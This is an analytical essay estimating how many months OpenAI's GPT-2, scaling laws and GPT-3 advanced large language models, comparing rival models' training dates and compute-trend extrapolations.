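# How much OpenAI's bet advanced the arrival of large language models

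## What it means to say OpenAI sped things up

A large language model is a neural network that learns to predict the next word in very large amounts of text. It has billions of parameters, the adjustable numbers inside the network. During training, a computer runs text through the network, compares its guess at each next word with the actual word, and shifts the parameters slightly in the direction that would have improved the guess. The parameter count is a rough measure of a model's size. Training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations (FLOP, for floating-point operations) in a training run, is a better measure of the effort behind it.

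Between 2018 and 2020 OpenAI, a laboratory in San Francisco, built three language models, GPT, GPT-2 and GPT-3, each more than ten times larger than the one before. Google, its London sister company DeepMind and a few others had models comparable to GPT-3 within about two years. OpenAI therefore seems to have brought large language models forward, but "OpenAI sped things up" can mean several things, and the estimate in months varies a good deal depending on which is meant.

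### GPT-2 and GPT-3

OpenAI announced GPT-2 on 14 February 2019. According to OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019), the model had 1.5 billion parameters and was trained on 40 gigabytes of text from 8 million web pages. OpenAI had not trained it for any particular task, yet it could answer some questions about a passage and write a page of coherent prose. Fearing misuse, OpenAI withheld the full model at first and released smaller versions in stages.

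*Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners* (Radford, Wu and colleagues, 2019) compared four models, from 117 million to 1,542 million parameters, and found that performance rose with size across tasks. Accuracy on LAMBADA, a test of predicting the last word of a passage, went from 46% for the smallest model to 63% for the largest. Even the largest underfit its training text, meaning that it had not yet learned all the patterns in it. These results are the part of the work most relevant to timing, because a reader at Google in February 2019 could have inferred from them that a bigger model would do better still.

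Eleven months later OpenAI put numbers on that inference. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, trained models of up to 1.5 billion parameters and fitted curves, known as scaling laws, that predict how a model's loss falls as parameters, data and compute grow. Loss measures how badly a model predicts the next word. With enough data, it was proportional to N^(−0.076), where N is the number of parameters, so each doubling of the model's size cut the loss by about 5%. That is a small gain, but it held steady over six orders of magnitude. If it continued to hold, a model 117 times the size of GPT-2 would have a loss about 30% lower (1 − 117^(−0.076)). The paper also found that most of any extra compute should go into a bigger model and only a little into more text. With ten times the compute, the best choice was a model about five times larger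 and not quite twice the data.

OpenAI carried out that extrapolation with GPT-3, which Brown, Mann and colleagues described in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* in May 2020. The model had 175 billion parameters and nearly the same design as GPT-2, and they called their method "relatively straightforward scaling up". In training, each parameter takes part in one multiplication and one addition for every token (a word or piece of a word), and computing the corrections takes about twice as many operations as that, for a total of six per parameter per token. Six times 175 billion parameters times 300 billion tokens is about 3.14 × 10^23 floating-point operations (FLOP). Google's T5, the earlier model in their comparison that used the most compute, had taken 3.3 × 10^22, roughly a tenth. They also trained seven smaller versions and found that the loss followed the predicted curve, with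 at most a slight departure, for two orders of magnitude of compute beyond the earlier data. Given a few worked examples in its input, GPT-3 scored 86% on LAMBADA, where the previous best was 68%.

GPT-3 was a bet because informed people expected it to fail or disappoint. Brown and colleagues quote other researchers who had concluded that the field should look elsewhere, because roughly doubling the size of a recent record-holder on LAMBADA had improved the score by only 1.5 points. Even Gwern, who argues strongly for scaling in *The Scaling Hypothesis*, an essay begun in 2020, recalls having thought that the curves were already bending and that growth past 100 billion parameters might be hard to justify. The project was also expensive. Ben Cottier's 2022 report for Rethink Priorities, *Understanding the diffusion of large language models*, estimates that the final training run cost about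 $12 million and computing for the whole project about $49 million, with wide margins on both.

The hardware, however, was within reach. Gwern points out that GPT-3 took only about twice the compute that OpenAI had estimated for AlphaGo Zero, the Go-playing program that DeepMind finished in 2017. On his account, a compute overhang had built up by 2020, meaning affordable computing power that no one had yet used to train the largest feasible model. If so, a world without OpenAI would have had the hardware, but nobody would yet have decided to spend the money on such a model.

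### Comparable to what, and arrived for whom

Cottier counts a rival as having caught up once it had a GPT-3-class model, which he defines as a dense language model trained on at least 10^23 FLOP and enough data to match. He uses compute because parameter counts can mislead. A dense model like GPT-3 uses all its parameters on every word, while a mixture-of-experts model uses only some of them, so its parameter count overstates its compute. Google had a very large mixture-of-experts model for translation in 2020, but nobody considered it equal to GPT-3.

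That threshold is about a third of the compute GPT-3 used, which leaves room for more efficient training. In 2022 DeepMind published better scaling laws than OpenAI's, and Cottier estimates that a developer who followed them could match GPT-3 with about a third of the compute. A model over the threshold may still be worse than GPT-3 if its developer wasted compute, so one also has to check its test scores.

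The size of the speed-up also depends on what "arrive" means. A model could be said to arrive when a laboratory has it, when the laboratory publishes a paper about it, or when the public can use it, and these dates can be far apart. DeepMind's first GPT-3-class model, Gopher, has a model date of December 2020 in its own documentation, but DeepMind didn't publish it until December 2021. Counting from GPT-3's publication in May 2020, DeepMind was seven months behind by the first date and nineteen by the second. Cottier gives the seven-month figure in his summary, but it compares the date OpenAI published with the date DeepMind had a model. OpenAI had GPT-3 for some months before it told anyone (he estimates that it held the paper back by about four), so the gap between when the two laboratories had their models was longer than seven months.

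Outsiders could see none of this at the time. On 26 October 2020 Gwern noted that no published dense model other than GPT-3 had passed even the 17 billion parameters of Microsoft's Turing-NLG. He argued that DeepMind and Google had the hardware, money and people to build a GPT-3 but lacked the conviction, though he wondered whether something was already under way in private. According to DeepMind, Gopher existed about two months later.

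### Three altered histories

The counterfactual date of an event is the date it would have happened if one stated thing had been different. To estimate OpenAI's influence, we could change at least three things.

Secret GPT-3 is the smallest change. OpenAI trains the model exactly as it did but never tells anyone. Rivals still have the GPT-2 paper and, from January 2020, the scaling laws. They may also hear rumours, since researchers talk and change employers. The first GPT-3-class model exists on the same day as it did in reality. Only the dates when rivals build their own, and when the rest of the world learns of such a model or gets to use one, can change. Cottier's best guess is that another group would have taken half a year to get there, but he imagined that the relevant papers, including the scaling laws, had never come out. Rivals in his scenario therefore have rather less to work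 with than they would if only GPT-3 were secret.

In the history without GPT-3, OpenAI publishes GPT-2 and the scaling laws and then spends its money on something else. Including the scaling laws is a judgement call, because largely the same people worked on them and on GPT-3, and the first led to the second. Including them seems cleaner, because Kaplan and colleagues' experiments used no model larger than GPT-2. Rivals then have a formula which implies that a much bigger model would be better, but no proof that it holds at that size.

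The no-scaling history removes everything OpenAI did after the first GPT of 2018, including GPT-2, its scaling laws and GPT-3. Their absence might have delayed large language models by years, but the first missing step, GPT-2, was small. Radford and colleagues made their second-smallest model about the same size as the largest version of BERT, Google's language model of 2018, and GPT-2 itself was between four and five times bigger. OpenAI acknowledged in its announcement that other researchers could reproduce the result. It is harder to say where OpenAI's staff would have worked. In their GPT-3 paper, Brown and colleagues credit Ilya Sutskever as an early advocate of scaling up models of this kind, and Jared Kaplan and Sam McCandlish with predicting that a giant language model would keep improving. If OpenAI had not let them act on these views, they might have pressed another laboratory to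 do so, and the delay would have been shorter.

Apart from that last complication, the delay should be longer in each history than in the one before it, because rivals know less. An estimate of the delay in one history should not be presented as an estimate for another.

### Lead, effect on rivals, acceleration

Suppose, with invented numbers, that OpenAI has GPT-3 in month 0 and its only rival has a comparable model in month 12. OpenAI's lead is then 12 months. Suppose also that the rival moved faster because it knew about GPT-3, and that it would have finished in month 18 without GPT-3. The effect on rivals is the six months by which GPT-3 brought the rival's model forward.

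Now delete GPT-3. The world waits until month 18 for a model that it actually had in month 0. Those 18 months are the acceleration: the counterfactual date of the first comparable model minus the actual date. It equals the lead plus the effect on the rival, because the stretch from month 0 to month 18 divides at month 12, the date on which the rival really finished:

18 − 0 = (12 − 0) + (18 − 12)

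OpenAI's lead over its rivals understates the total speedup by six months here, because GPT-3 also hurried those rivals by six months. Those six months are only GPT-3's effect on rivals, so they have to be added to the lead to get the total.

The sum works because the same rival comes first in both histories. With several rivals it can fail. Take three:

| Rival | Has a model (actual history) | Effect of GPT-3 | Would have had one without GPT-3 |
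|---|---|---|---|
| A | month 12 | 12 months | month 24 |
| B | month 15 | 5 months | month 20 |
| C | month 20 | 2 months | month 22 |

Rival A was the first to catch up, but mostly because GPT-3 led it to move faster. Without GPT-3, rival B would have got there first, in month 20, so the acceleration is 20 months. Adding GPT-3's effect on A to the lead would have given 24 months, and adding its effect on B would have given 17. The correct method is to work out when each rival would have got there without GPT-3 and take the earliest date. As long as the table lists every rival, the acceleration is at least the lead plus the smallest effect on any rival, and at most the lead plus the effect on the rival that actually came first. Here that range is 14 to 24 months.

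The list may well be incomplete, because GPT-3 can slow rivals down as well as speed them up. A company that never trained its own model because it could pay OpenAI to use GPT-3 does not appear in the actual record. Without GPT-3, it might have built one by month 17, which would reduce the acceleration to 17 months.

Uncertainty about when rivals would have finished also brings forward the expected date of the first model without OpenAI. If two rivals would each have finished in month 12 or month 24, independently and with even odds, each has an average date of month 18. But the chance that at least one finishes in month 12 is three quarters, so the average date of the first model is month 15. An estimate that considers only the most likely successor will therefore tend to overstate how much OpenAI sped things up.

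### Why the record does not settle it

Only the actual dates in that table come from the historical record. Everyone who built a GPT-3-class model after GPT-3's publication knew that GPT-3 existed and roughly how OpenAI had made it. The dates of those later models show how quickly a capable laboratory could follow OpenAI, but not whether it would have tried without OpenAI's example.

DeepMind had Gopher only seven months after GPT-3's paper, which is consistent with two explanations. DeepMind may have been well on its way in May 2020 and would have finished at about the same time regardless, in which case OpenAI's effect on it was small. Or it may have read the paper, changed its plans and moved quickly, in which case the effect could be large. Cottier leans towards the second explanation. In his case studies, DeepMind and Google already had the engineers, data and computing power, but were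 held back by not seeing how useful such a model would be and how predictable the gains from scale were. Gwern makes a similar point by quoting the mathematician Norbert Wiener, who said of the atomic bomb that a scientist who knows a problem has an answer is already about halfway to finding it. If that is right, GPT-3's existence was the most valuable thing OpenAI gave its competitors, and the dates of their models are a poor guide to what they would have done alone.

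In a multiple discovery, two or more parties reach the same result independently at about the same time. If DeepMind had trained Gopher without knowing about GPT-3, that would have shown that OpenAI's bet changed the date by very little. But after May 2020 every laboratory knew about GPT-3, so the absence of an independent equivalent does not show that nobody else was close.

Models released before that month at least partly avoid this problem. Brown and colleagues list language models of 8, 11 and 17 billion parameters that Nvidia, Google and Microsoft built in 2019 and early 2020, when they could not have been copying GPT-3 because OpenAI had not yet announced it. Others were therefore already scaling up, but they were still well short of GPT-3. T5, the 11-billion-parameter model, used about a third of the compute that would put it in GPT-3's class. This is direct evidence about a history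 without GPT-3, but weaker evidence about one in which OpenAI did no scaling, since all three models appeared after GPT-2 and their makers had seen it. Judging what rivals would have done next requires looking at how fast training compute was already growing, what people inside the laboratories have since said about their plans, and how far behind the second inventor has usually been in other fields.

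## When rival laboratories trained comparable models

It is easy to find when rival laboratories published their models, but harder to find when they trained them. For several Google models, the training dates come from *Carbon Emissions and Large Neural Network Training* (Patterson, Gonzalez and colleagues, 2021), which estimates the electricity used and carbon dioxide released in training large language models. Most of the researchers worked at Google, so for Google's own models they could give the month of the run, the number of chips, the days of training and the total FLOP.

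The table below compares those dates with those of other laboratories, roughly in the order the models were created. "Over 10^23" means Cottier counts the model as GPT-3-class. Compute for Gopher and PaLM is calculated, as for GPT-3, at six operations per parameter per token, with 300 billion tokens for Gopher and 780 billion for PaLM. A dash means there is no firm figure.

| Model | Developer | Trained | Made public | Parameters (billions) | Type | Training compute (FLOP) |
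|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Megatron-LM | Nvidia | — | Sep 2019 | 8.3 | Dense | — |
| T5 | Google | Sep 2019 | Oct 2019 | 11 | Dense | 4.05 × 10^22 |
| GPT-3 | OpenAI | Oct 2019 to Feb 2020 (estimate) | May 2020 | 175 | Dense | 3.14 × 10^23 |
| Meena | Google | Dec 2019 | Jan 2020 | 2.6 | Dense | 1.12 × 10^23 |
| Turing-NLG | Microsoft | — | Feb 2020 | 17 | Dense | — |
| GShard | Google | Apr 2020 | Jun 2020 | 619 | Mixture-of-experts | 1.33 × 10^22 |
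| Switch Transformer | Google | Oct 2020 | Jan 2021 | 1,500 | Mixture-of-experts | 8.22 × 10^22 |
| Gopher | DeepMind | Nov to Dec 2020 | Dec 2021 | 280 | Dense | about 5 × 10^23 |
| PanGu-alpha | Huawei and Peng Cheng Lab | — | Apr 2021 | 200 | Dense | under 10^23 |
| HyperCLOVA | Naver | — | May 2021 | 204 | Dense | over 10^23 |
| LaMDA | Google | — | May 2021 (paper Jan 2022) | 137 | Dense | 3.55 × 10^23 |
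| Jurassic-1 | AI21 Labs | — | Aug 2021 | 178 | Dense | over 10^23 |
| Megatron-Turing NLG | Microsoft and Nvidia | — | Oct 2021 | 530 | Dense | over 10^23 |
| PaLM | Google | — | Apr 2022 | 540 | Dense | about 2.5 × 10^24 |

By parameter count, Google's Switch Transformer would lead and GPT-3 would come ninth. But Switch and GShard are mixture-of-experts models, and according to Patterson and colleagues, GShard uses only about 0.25% of its parameters on any one token and Switch about 0.10%. Training GShard took 3.1 days on 1,024 of Google's TPU chips, or 4% of GPT-3's compute, and training Switch took about a quarter of GPT-3's compute, so neither is close to GPT-3-class. *Survey of different Large Language Model Architectures* (2024) classes PaLM as sparse too, but PaLM uses all 540 billion parameters on every token, and Cottier rightly counts it as dense.

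GShard has some bearing on timing because Google ran it in April 2020, a month before OpenAI published the GPT-3 paper. It was a translation model that used a mixture-of-experts method Google researchers had described in 2017. Google was therefore already building very large models for its own reasons, although GShard was much cheaper to train than GPT-3 and had a narrower purpose.

T5 was also less far behind than OpenAI's figures imply. Brown and colleagues at OpenAI put its training compute at 3.3 × 10^22 FLOP, but Patterson and colleagues, who had Google's own measurements, put it at 4.05 × 10^22. The threshold is still two and a half times that amount.

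### When OpenAI had GPT-3

Brown and colleagues do not say when GPT-3 was trained. Cottier's best guess is that training ended in October 2019, seven months before the paper came out. He allows three of those months for testing the model and writing the paper, a figure he says is based on intuition, and estimates that OpenAI held the paper back for the other four. He also warns that the data in his database, which includes these estimates, are incomplete and that his sources are not always the most reliable.

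Toby Shevlane, who interviewed OpenAI staff for research on how laboratories release their models, quotes one senior member as saying that "GPT-3 existed for a long time before the paper came out." The same person said that OpenAI had delayed the paper by some months, partly out of concern about advanced AI, and that the wait was tense because another laboratory might publish first. So at least one well-placed person at OpenAI thought a rival could be close behind. That person did not say when training ended, so "a long time" could mean three months or seven.

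Other evidence is compatible with a later date. Patterson and colleagues say that GPT-3 was trained in "2020", but this is weak evidence because they give a month for each Google model and only a year for GPT-3, and they don't list the date among the things OpenAI measured. They also say the run took 14.8 days on 10,000 Nvidia processors in a Microsoft data centre. Microsoft announced its first investment in OpenAI in July 2019, so to finish in October the two companies would have had to get a very large cluster working within about three months. That is possible, but it makes Cottier's date look early.

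"Language Models are Few-Shot Learners" reports that GPT-3 was trained on monthly snapshots of the web from 2016 to 2019, so the training run cannot have started before 2019. The paper also compares GPT-3 with RAG, a question-answering system whose own paper dates from May 2020. OpenAI was therefore still revising the manuscript in the last weeks before publication, though the model itself may have been finished earlier.

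If OpenAI needed at least three months to test GPT-3 and write its long paper, training ended by the end of February 2020. A reasonable range for the end of training is October 2019 to February 2020. DeepMind finished training Gopher in December 2020, ten to fourteen months later. Counting from GPT-3's publication instead gives a gap of seven months.

### Why Meena does not count

Meena, a chatbot that Google trained in December 2019, is the awkward case in the table. Google may have trained it while OpenAI was still working on GPT-3. Its training compute, 1.12 × 10^23 FLOP, is above Cottier's threshold and within a factor of three of GPT-3's. Judged by compute alone, Google would have been level with OpenAI, or even ahead.

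Google used the compute very differently. *Towards a Human-like Open-Domain Chatbot* (Adiwardana, Luong and colleagues, 2020) describes a small model trained repeatedly on the same text.

| | Meena | GPT-3 |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 2.6 billion | 175 billion |
| Training text | 61 billion tokens of social media conversations | about 500 billion tokens of web pages, books and Wikipedia |
| Tokens processed in training | about 10 trillion | 300 billion |
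| Passes through the text | 164 | less than one for most of it, 3.4 at most |
| Longest input | 128 tokens | 2,048 tokens |

Training a small model on many tokens can take as much compute as training a larger model on fewer. Meena processed 33 times as many tokens as GPT-3, but nearly all of them were repeats. Adiwardana and colleagues noticed that the model had begun to overfit, meaning that its predictions on the training text kept improving while its predictions on new text got worse. To counter this, they had to use the standard remedy of randomly switching off some connections during training. This is why Cottier's definition requires enough data as well as enough compute.

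GPT-3 had 67 times as many parameters as Meena. According to OpenAI's scaling laws, this should make GPT-3's loss roughly 27% lower, provided that both models have enough fresh text. Meena did not have enough, so its real disadvantage was probably greater. It also learned only from conversations and could take in only exchanges too short to include the long lists of worked examples from which GPT-3 picked up new tasks.

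Google could have trained a much larger model with the compute it used for Meena. At six operations per parameter per token, that compute would have trained a model of about 62 billion parameters on 300 billion tokens. The largest dense model published before GPT-3, Turing-NLG, was less than a third of that size. Meena took 30 days on 1,024 TPU chips, and at the same speed those chips would have done all of GPT-3's training computation in about 84 days.

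Google would have faced an engineering problem, though. Each processor core that trained Meena had 16 gigabytes of memory, enough for a complete copy of the model. A model of 62 billion parameters does not fit in that space, so engineers must split it across many chips and keep the parts synchronized. *Scaling Language Models* (Rae, Borgeaud and colleagues, 2021) reports that Gopher's parameters and the training algorithm's working data took up 2.5 terabytes, which the team spread over its chips with a combination of techniques. Nvidia had published code for splitting models in September 2019, with Megatron-LM, and Google built its own for GShard, which ran four months after Meena. Google seems to have had the hardware for a GPT-3-class model by the end of 2019 and most of the software by the spring of 2020.

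The Meena team also drew a lesson about scale. They trained many versions of their chatbot that differed in how well they predicted text, and asked people to rate whether the replies made sense and were specific to the conversation. Prediction quality explained 93% of the variation in the ratings. The best version that relied on the network alone scored 72%, against 86% for people, and the team suggested that better prediction might close the gap. In January 2020, four months before the GPT-3 paper, they concluded that a bigger network with more data was enough, without specially designed components. But they were studying chatbots, and they already knew about OpenAI's work from the year before, because they gave the size of GPT-2 and its data for comparison.

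### Gopher and a year of silence

According to its paper on Gopher, DeepMind trained the model for 920 hours, a little over five weeks, in November and December 2020, in a Google data centre in Georgia. It published the paper a year later. In a summary for Rethink Priorities, Cottier estimates that DeepMind could have published nine months earlier, and that it waited partly to delay wide access to a powerful model, as OpenAI did.

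The twelve months between Gopher's training and its publication were far longer than usual for the time. Google made T5 and Meena public about a month after their training runs, GShard after about two months and Switch after about three. Meta wanted to publish OPT-175B, its deliberate copy of GPT-3, and still took four months from the end of training to the paper in May 2022. GPT-3's delay of three to seven months was therefore not far outside the ordinary.

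Gopher's design suggests that DeepMind had read the GPT-3 paper when it settled the details. Rae and colleagues started from GPT-2's design, with two changes, but they matched GPT-3 by training on windows of 2,048 tokens and stopping after 300 billion tokens. They had collected about 2.35 trillion tokens, and there is no obvious technical reason to stop at 300 billion. The simplest explanation is that DeepMind wanted a model it could compare directly with GPT-3.

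Gopher is not an independent invention, but DeepMind might have trained a large model without OpenAI. A laboratory that already planned to train one would still have used a published recipe for the final choices, and DeepMind's staff have given their own accounts of when the work began.

### LaMDA, the model that Google did not name

Google's first GPT-3-class model is harder to date. Google announced LaMDA, a chatbot and the successor to Meena, in May 2021 and published the paper in January 2022. *LaMDA* (Thoppilan, De Freitas and colleagues, 2022) reports that the largest version has 137 billion parameters and took 3.55 × 10^23 FLOP to train, more than GPT-3, but does not give the training date.

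Other Google researchers had been using LaMDA well before January 2022. According to *Google LaMDA LLM*, an index of papers on Gwern's website, Google did not let them name the model or even confirm that they had used it. They wrote instead of a family of dense language models with up to 137 billion parameters, trained on web documents and dialogue. The index gives rules of thumb for identifying the model used in Google papers from 2021 and 2022. A model under 20 billion parameters is probably T5, one above 200 billion is a mixture-of-experts model such as Switch, and a dense one above 150 billion may be DeepMind's Gopher.

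In August and September 2021, Google published papers on writing computer programs and on zero-shot learning, in which a model attempts tasks without worked examples. Each paper used an unnamed model of 137 billion parameters. Google later confirmed the connection to LaMDA. In *LaMDA*, a post on Google's research blog, Cheng and Thoppilan (2022) wrote that teams across the company had already used the pre-trained model widely, including for both of these purposes.

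So the full-sized model existed by August 2021. If it was also the model behind the May announcement, Google must have begun training it by the middle of March, since the run took 57.7 days. The public record gives no firm earliest date. Google could have trained it in the autumn of 2020, before DeepMind trained Gopher, in which case OpenAI's lead over its first rival was shorter than ten to fourteen months. An unreported model can only shorten the lead, so that range is best read as an upper limit.

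Thoppilan and colleagues trained LaMDA on 1,024 TPU chips of the same generation that Google had used for Meena. They ran the chips for about twice as long and got more work out of each one. LaMDA has about 50 times as many parameters as Meena but took only 3.2 times the compute, because it was trained on far fewer tokens. By the usual rule, it processed about 430 billion tokens, or 15% of the text that Google had collected for it. Google went from Meena, which does not count as GPT-3-class, to LaMDA, which does, on the same kind of machine, mainly by making the network larger and repeating less text.

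### How the models compared

GPT-3, Gopher and PaLM all have scores on the three tests below. The scores on LAMBADA, the last-word test, are from runs without worked examples. Natural Questions contains factual questions that people typed into Google, which the models answer from memory after seeing examples. MMLU contains multiple-choice exam questions in 57 subjects.

| Test (% correct) | GPT-3 | Gopher | PaLM |
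|---|---|---|---|
| LAMBADA | 76 | 75 | 78 |
| Natural Questions | 30 | 28 | 40 |
| MMLU | 44 | 60 | 69 |

Gopher was about level with GPT-3 on the first two tests and well ahead on the exam questions. Rae and colleagues found a similar pattern across 152 tasks. For 124 of them, they could compare Gopher with published scores from earlier language models, and it beat the best of those scores on roughly 81%. The gains were largest in reading comprehension and fact-checking and smaller in logic and mathematics. The best earlier model was not always GPT-3, so Gopher should have beaten GPT-3 alone at least as often. DeepMind had caught up with OpenAI's model of a year earlier, and overtaken it on tests of knowledge, using about 1.6 times the compute.

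PaLM did better than GPT-3 on all three tests, by a wide margin on two. Google trained it with about eight times GPT-3's compute and published it 23 months after the GPT-3 paper. That gap is a poor guide to how long rivals needed to match GPT-3, because PaLM went well beyond it.

LaMDA is hard to compare with GPT-3 because Thoppilan and colleagues did not run the tests that OpenAI had used. They tested it as a conversation partner, on whether its replies were sensible, safe and well supported by sources, and found that larger versions gave better conversation but that size alone did much less for safety and accuracy. The closest to a direct comparison comes from a Google team that trained the 137-billion-parameter model further on written instructions, in a paper that did not name the model. The team reported that the result, called FLAN, beat GPT-3 on 20 of 25 datasets when neither was given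 worked examples. FLAN was an improved LaMDA, so this does not show that the original was GPT-3's equal. *Google LaMDA LLM* rates the two models about equal in capability and suggests that this is because Google had better training text. Better text may have helped, but LaMDA's compute was 13% higher than GPT-3's, which would account for rough equality without it.

### What the dates leave open

The public first heard of comparable models from other companies in May 2021, twelve months after the GPT-3 paper, when Google announced LaMDA and the South Korean company Naver announced HyperCLOVA. Google and DeepMind did not publish papers with full details until the winter of 2021 to 2022. Cottier's summary is inconsistent. He gives December 2020 as the date of the first model better than GPT-3 but elsewhere says that rivals produced theirs "as early as May 2021", which fits only the public announcements.

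Judged only by when they became public, rival models came in a wave in 2021. PanGu-alpha, HyperCLOVA, LaMDA, Jurassic-1 and Megatron-Turing NLG all appeared between April and October, and Gopher followed in December. One explanation is that chips had become cheap enough and software good enough for several companies to build such models at about the same time, with or without OpenAI. The models' sizes suggest that imitation also played a part. Three companies in three countries chose 178, 200 and 204 billion parameters, all slightly more than GPT-3's 175 billion. If each had chosen a size based only on what it could afford, the sizes would probably have varied more. A company that wanted to announce a bigger model than GPT-3 would likely choose a size in this range.

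PanGu-alpha had more parameters than GPT-3 but was trained on much less text. Cottier leaves it out of his list of GPT-3-class models, which for a dense model of this kind means that its developers used less than 10^23 FLOP. That much compute would train a 200-billion-parameter model on at most about 83 billion tokens, under a third of the number used to train GPT-3.

The dates are also consistent with DeepMind starting either before or after it read OpenAI's paper. Gopher's training run began six months after the paper came out. According to Cottier, Meta produced OPT-175B in 78 days, including 33 days of training. Meta had better chips and better public software in 2022 than DeepMind had in 2020, and a published example to copy, but a laboratory with DeepMind's resources could plausibly have gone from reading about GPT-3 to training Gopher in half a year.

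Megatron-LM came out before GPT-3, but Nvidia's researchers wrote that they had focused on designs similar to OpenAI's GPT-2. Nvidia then released the code, and according to Cottier, AI21 Labs used it for Jurassic-1, and Microsoft and Nvidia used it for Megatron-Turing NLG. So some of the large models of 2021 built on GPT-2 through Nvidia's work, whatever their developers took from GPT-3.

Google's work from Meena to LaMDA is the best candidate for a path that a rival would have followed without OpenAI's bet. By January 2020 the team had concluded that larger chatbots were better, and it had a machine that could train a GPT-3-class model. But OpenAI's influence is hard to separate even here, because Thoppilan and colleagues open their paper with GPT-3 as the example of what scaling can achieve, then discuss Meena, and write that these successes together inspired LaMDA.

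## What the trend in training compute predicted

Models released before May 2020 could not have copied GPT-3, so forecasters can use them to estimate when a comparable model would have come without it. They plot each model's training compute against its publication date, fit a line through the points, and extend the line to GPT-3's compute. The date at that point on the line is when the trend predicted a model of that size. If GPT-3 came out earlier, the difference is an estimate of how much OpenAI sped up the arrival of such models.

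The trend line is straight only on a logarithmic scale, where each step up is a tenfold increase, or one order of magnitude. Its slope of 0.8 orders of magnitude a year means compute grows about 6.3-fold every year (10^0.8) and tenfold every 15 months (1 ÷ 0.8 = 1.25 years). A model with ten times the compute the line gives for its date is therefore 15 months ahead of the trend.

Cottier made a calculation of this kind in 2022 and concluded that GPT-3 came 11 months earlier than expected, with a 90% interval of 5 to 17 months. That figure is an average of three very different estimates of 25, 2 and 12 months.

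### Cottier's three estimates

For the first estimate, Cottier used a chart by Epoch, a research group that collects data on AI models. He removed GPT-3 and all later models, then extended five trend lines to 3 × 10^23 FLOP. The lines differ in which models they include and when they start. Epoch dates the start of the deep learning era to around 2010 and the start of the large-scale era to late 2015.

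| Models in the line | Slope (orders of magnitude a year) | GPT-3's compute due | Months after GPT-3's paper | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language models, deep learning era | 0.8 | Oct 2021 | 17 | 0.4 |
| Language models, large-scale era | 1.1 | Feb 2021 | 9 | 0.2 |
| All models, deep learning era | — | Feb 2023 | 33 | 0.2 |
| Unusually large models only | 0.3 | Mar 2022 | 22 | 0.1 |
| All models, large-scale era | 0.4 | Oct 2026 | 75 | 0.1 |

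The weighted average is 24.9 months, which gives June 2022. (The last row should be 77 months, but the correction barely changes the result.) Cottier gave the first row the most weight because it covers only language models and has more data points than the second. The last row has a weight of only 0.1 but contributes 7.5 of the 25 months, and without it the average would be about 19 months.

Cottier recognized this estimate's main weakness. A line through all the models predicts when an average model will reach GPT-3's compute, rather than when the first one will. He gave the estimate a weight of 30%.

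His second estimate was meant to fix this by accounting for how far the largest language models usually lie above the line. Meena was about 11 times above it, and a 2014 translation model was about 18 times above. The biggest outlier, a 2016 translation system called GNMT, was about 350 times above, which he thought too extreme to shape anyone's expectations. He judged by eye that models ten times above the line were common, so he calculated when the line would reach 3 × 10^22 FLOP, a tenth of GPT-3's compute. The result was late July 2020, two months after the GPT-3 paper. He thought this estimate less rigorous but closer to what he wanted to know, and gave it 50%.

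The third estimate comes from one conversation. A researcher who had trained large language models at an AI safety laboratory told Cottier that "GPT-3 probably pushed other labs in this direction about a year earlier" than they would otherwise have gone. Cottier counted this as 12 months, or May 2021, and gave it 20% because it was an offhand remark. The full calculation is:

0.3 × 25 + 0.5 × 2 + 0.2 × 12 = 7.5 + 1.0 + 2.4 = 10.9 months

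### How much the result depends on the weights

Small changes to these choices move the result a long way.

| Version of the calculation | Months early |
|---|---|
| Cottier's weights | 10.9 |
| Equal weights | 13.0 |
| Without the average trend | 4.9 |
| Without the shifted trend | 19.8 |
| Without the researcher's remark | 10.6 |
| Without the 75-month line in the first estimate | 9.2 |
| Shifting the trend by half an order of magnitude instead of one | 14.7 |

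The researcher's remark hardly affects the result, which depends mostly on the relative weight of the first two estimates. Both come from the same trend line. The first is the 17 months in the first row of the table of lines, and the second subtracts the 15 months that the line takes to grow tenfold, which leaves two. Whether GPT-3 came two months early or 17 therefore depends on how large an outlier one should have expected, which Cottier judged from a chart.

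The interval of 5 to 17 months is too narrow. Cottier measured the spread of the five lines, leaving out the 75-month one, and got a standard deviation of 10 months. He then treated 10 months either side as the 90% range for each of his three estimates. But if errors follow a bell curve, one standard deviation covers only about 68% of cases, and covering 90% takes about 1.64 standard deviations, or 16 months. Correcting this widens the final interval to between 1 and 21 months. Cottier also combined the three estimates as if their errors were independent, though he warned that this was wrong for the first two, which use the same data. If the errors in those two rise and fall together, the interval widens further, to between about −3 and 24 months. A negative number would mean that GPT-3 came late, so the interval doesn't quite rule out that OpenAI was behind the trend.

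The third estimate, the researcher's, is also of the effect on rivals, whereas the trend lines estimate the acceleration, which includes OpenAI's lead as well and would normally be larger. If the researcher was right about the 12 months, the third estimate should have raised the average more than it did.

### Typical models, record models and other kinds of AI

A different fit seems at first to support the shorter answer. *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning* (2022) covers 121 notable models from 1952 to 2022. It identifies a separate group of 16 very large models, starting in late 2015, that used about 100 times as much compute as the rest. Their compute doubled every 9.9 months, and the fit runs from 4 × 10^21 FLOP in September 2015 to 8 × 10^23 in 2022. A line between those endpoints reaches GPT-3's compute in late 2020, while the published, rounded slope of 0.4 orders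 of magnitude per year gives about June. By this fit, GPT-3 was at most about seven months early.

But that fit uses data up to 2022, which include GPT-3 and the models that followed it. Cottier's line for unusually large models used only data from before GPT-3, and it put the date at March 2022. Some of the gap between the two dates may come from differences in which models count as large. The rest probably comes from GPT-3 and its successors pulling the line towards themselves, which makes GPT-3 look more ordinary than it was.

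OpenAI had published a much steeper trend in 2018. According to AI Impacts' *Trend in compute used in training for headline AI results*, OpenAI found that the compute of the largest training runs had doubled every 3.5 months since 2012. AI Impacts, a research group that studies the pace of AI progress, had not verified the calculation. GPT-3 came later than that trend implied. It used about twice the compute of DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero of 2017, and the trend implied a run of that size by the spring of 2018. By May 2020, the largest run would have used about 300 times as much compute as AlphaGo Zero.

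GPT-3 was more than two years late compared with the largest training runs of any kind, but early compared with other language models. OpenAI's contribution was to use that much compute to train a model on text.

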